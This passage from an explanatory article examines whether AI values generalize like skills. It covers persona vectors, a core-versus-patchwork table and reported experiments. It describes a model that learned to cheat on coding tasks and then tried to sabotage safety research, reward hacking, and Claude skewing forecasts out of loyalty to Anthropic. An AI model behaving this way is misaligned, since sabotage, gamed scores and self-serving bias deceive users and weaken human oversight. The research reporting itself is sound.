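Evans told Qureshi that he would expect narrow ethical training to improve a misaligned model's wider behaviour, so in that sense the effect is symmetrical. In practice the two directions still differ, because developers want one quite specific kind of good behaviour and there are many ways to fall short of it, from Nazi sympathies to indifference. Anthropic's description of the character it wants for Claude runs to about 100 pages, including how to weigh ethics against what a user asks for. Developers also need great reliability, because if a billion people use a chatbot in a month and one in a thousand meets seriously misaligned behaviour, a million people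 are affected.

Alignment could seem to generalize worse than competence partly because people hold it to a higher standard. A model that solves 97 percent of mathematics problems is impressive, but one that deceives people in 3 percent of conversations is unacceptable, even though both fail at the same rate. Skills would also look worse if they were judged as strictly. The need for such high reliability is a good reason to worry about alignment, but it doesn't show that training is any worse at teaching values.

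### Whether a patchwork has a goal to change

Treating the goal as a free parameter makes most sense for a system with one planner that takes a goal as its input. In a pure patchwork, each skill might come with its own purpose. A chess skill would aim at checkmate and a sales skill at closing a deal, with no goal in common. Nobody could redirect the whole system by changing one setting, and it couldn't devote all its skills to one bad end. Its values could still be bad, but it would misbehave through many separate faults in individual skills.

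Language models aren't a pure patchwork in this sense. When Anthropic trained a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks, the model later made what Evans considers a reasonable attempt to sabotage safety research in a real codebase. It kept its programming ability but used it for a different purpose. Persona vectors also change how a model uses many skills at once, even though researchers have found only piecemeal planning in the models they have examined. In the firm of specialists, changing the persona is like appointing a director who tells everyone to cheat customers. This can corrupt both the tax advice and the surgery without teaching either specialist anything new.

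A persona is much vaguer than a utility function. It influences how the model behaves and what it tends to pursue, but it doesn't rank all possible outcomes. An assistant with a malicious persona might insult one user and put poison in another's recipe without a plan connecting the two. Evans currently guesses that a model's most sophisticated agency works through its persona, with no hidden agent underneath. He thinks reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task properly, may be an exception, because the drive to maximize reward may not be fully part of the assistant's character.

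Values and competence also affect each other in ways that the formula with $P$ and $U$ doesn't allow. When Evans's team asked Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst, it gave lower estimates if the user had mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not Google or OpenAI, which suggests that loyalty to Anthropic biased its predictions. Jagadeesh and colleagues, however, found that their training in good behaviour raised the model's score on a software engineering test from 23.4 to 30.5 percent, perhaps because checking claims and admitting uncertainty also help with programming.

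### Four combinations

Competence and values could each have a core or be a patchwork, which gives four possibilities. For values, a core means a compact disposition, such as a persona, that governs behaviour in many domains, whether or not developers wanted it.

| | Values have a core | Values are a patchwork |
|---|---|---|
| **Competence has a core** | Skills and character both reach new domains. If training instilled the right character, the system behaves well almost everywhere. If not, it is capably harmful almost everywhere, and tests in one domain should reveal a lot about others. | Skills reach new domains but good behaviour often doesn't. The system does unfamiliar work well and for the wrong ends, as the asymmetry argument predicts. |
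| **Competence is a patchwork** | Character reaches further than skill. In unfamiliar work, a good system is well-meaning but clumsy, and a bad one is malicious but often fails. | Both fail unpredictably in new domains. Harm is mostly local and occurs where a skill carries over without the restraint that should go with it. Tests in one domain say little about others. |

Emergent misalignment and the health-only experiment fit the left-hand column best. The seafood recipes partly fit the right-hand column, because they show that a disposition can depend on an arbitrary trigger. None of these results is enough to decide which column is right for this row.

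A system can also move between cells as it works. If it starts in the bottom right and can learn from its failures, feedback will repair and extend its skills first, because failed plans are easier to notice than bad aims. After enough practice, it could behave much like the system in the top right without acquiring a core. A system that starts in the bottom left would become more capable in the same way, and would keep its original character unless its own learning changed it.
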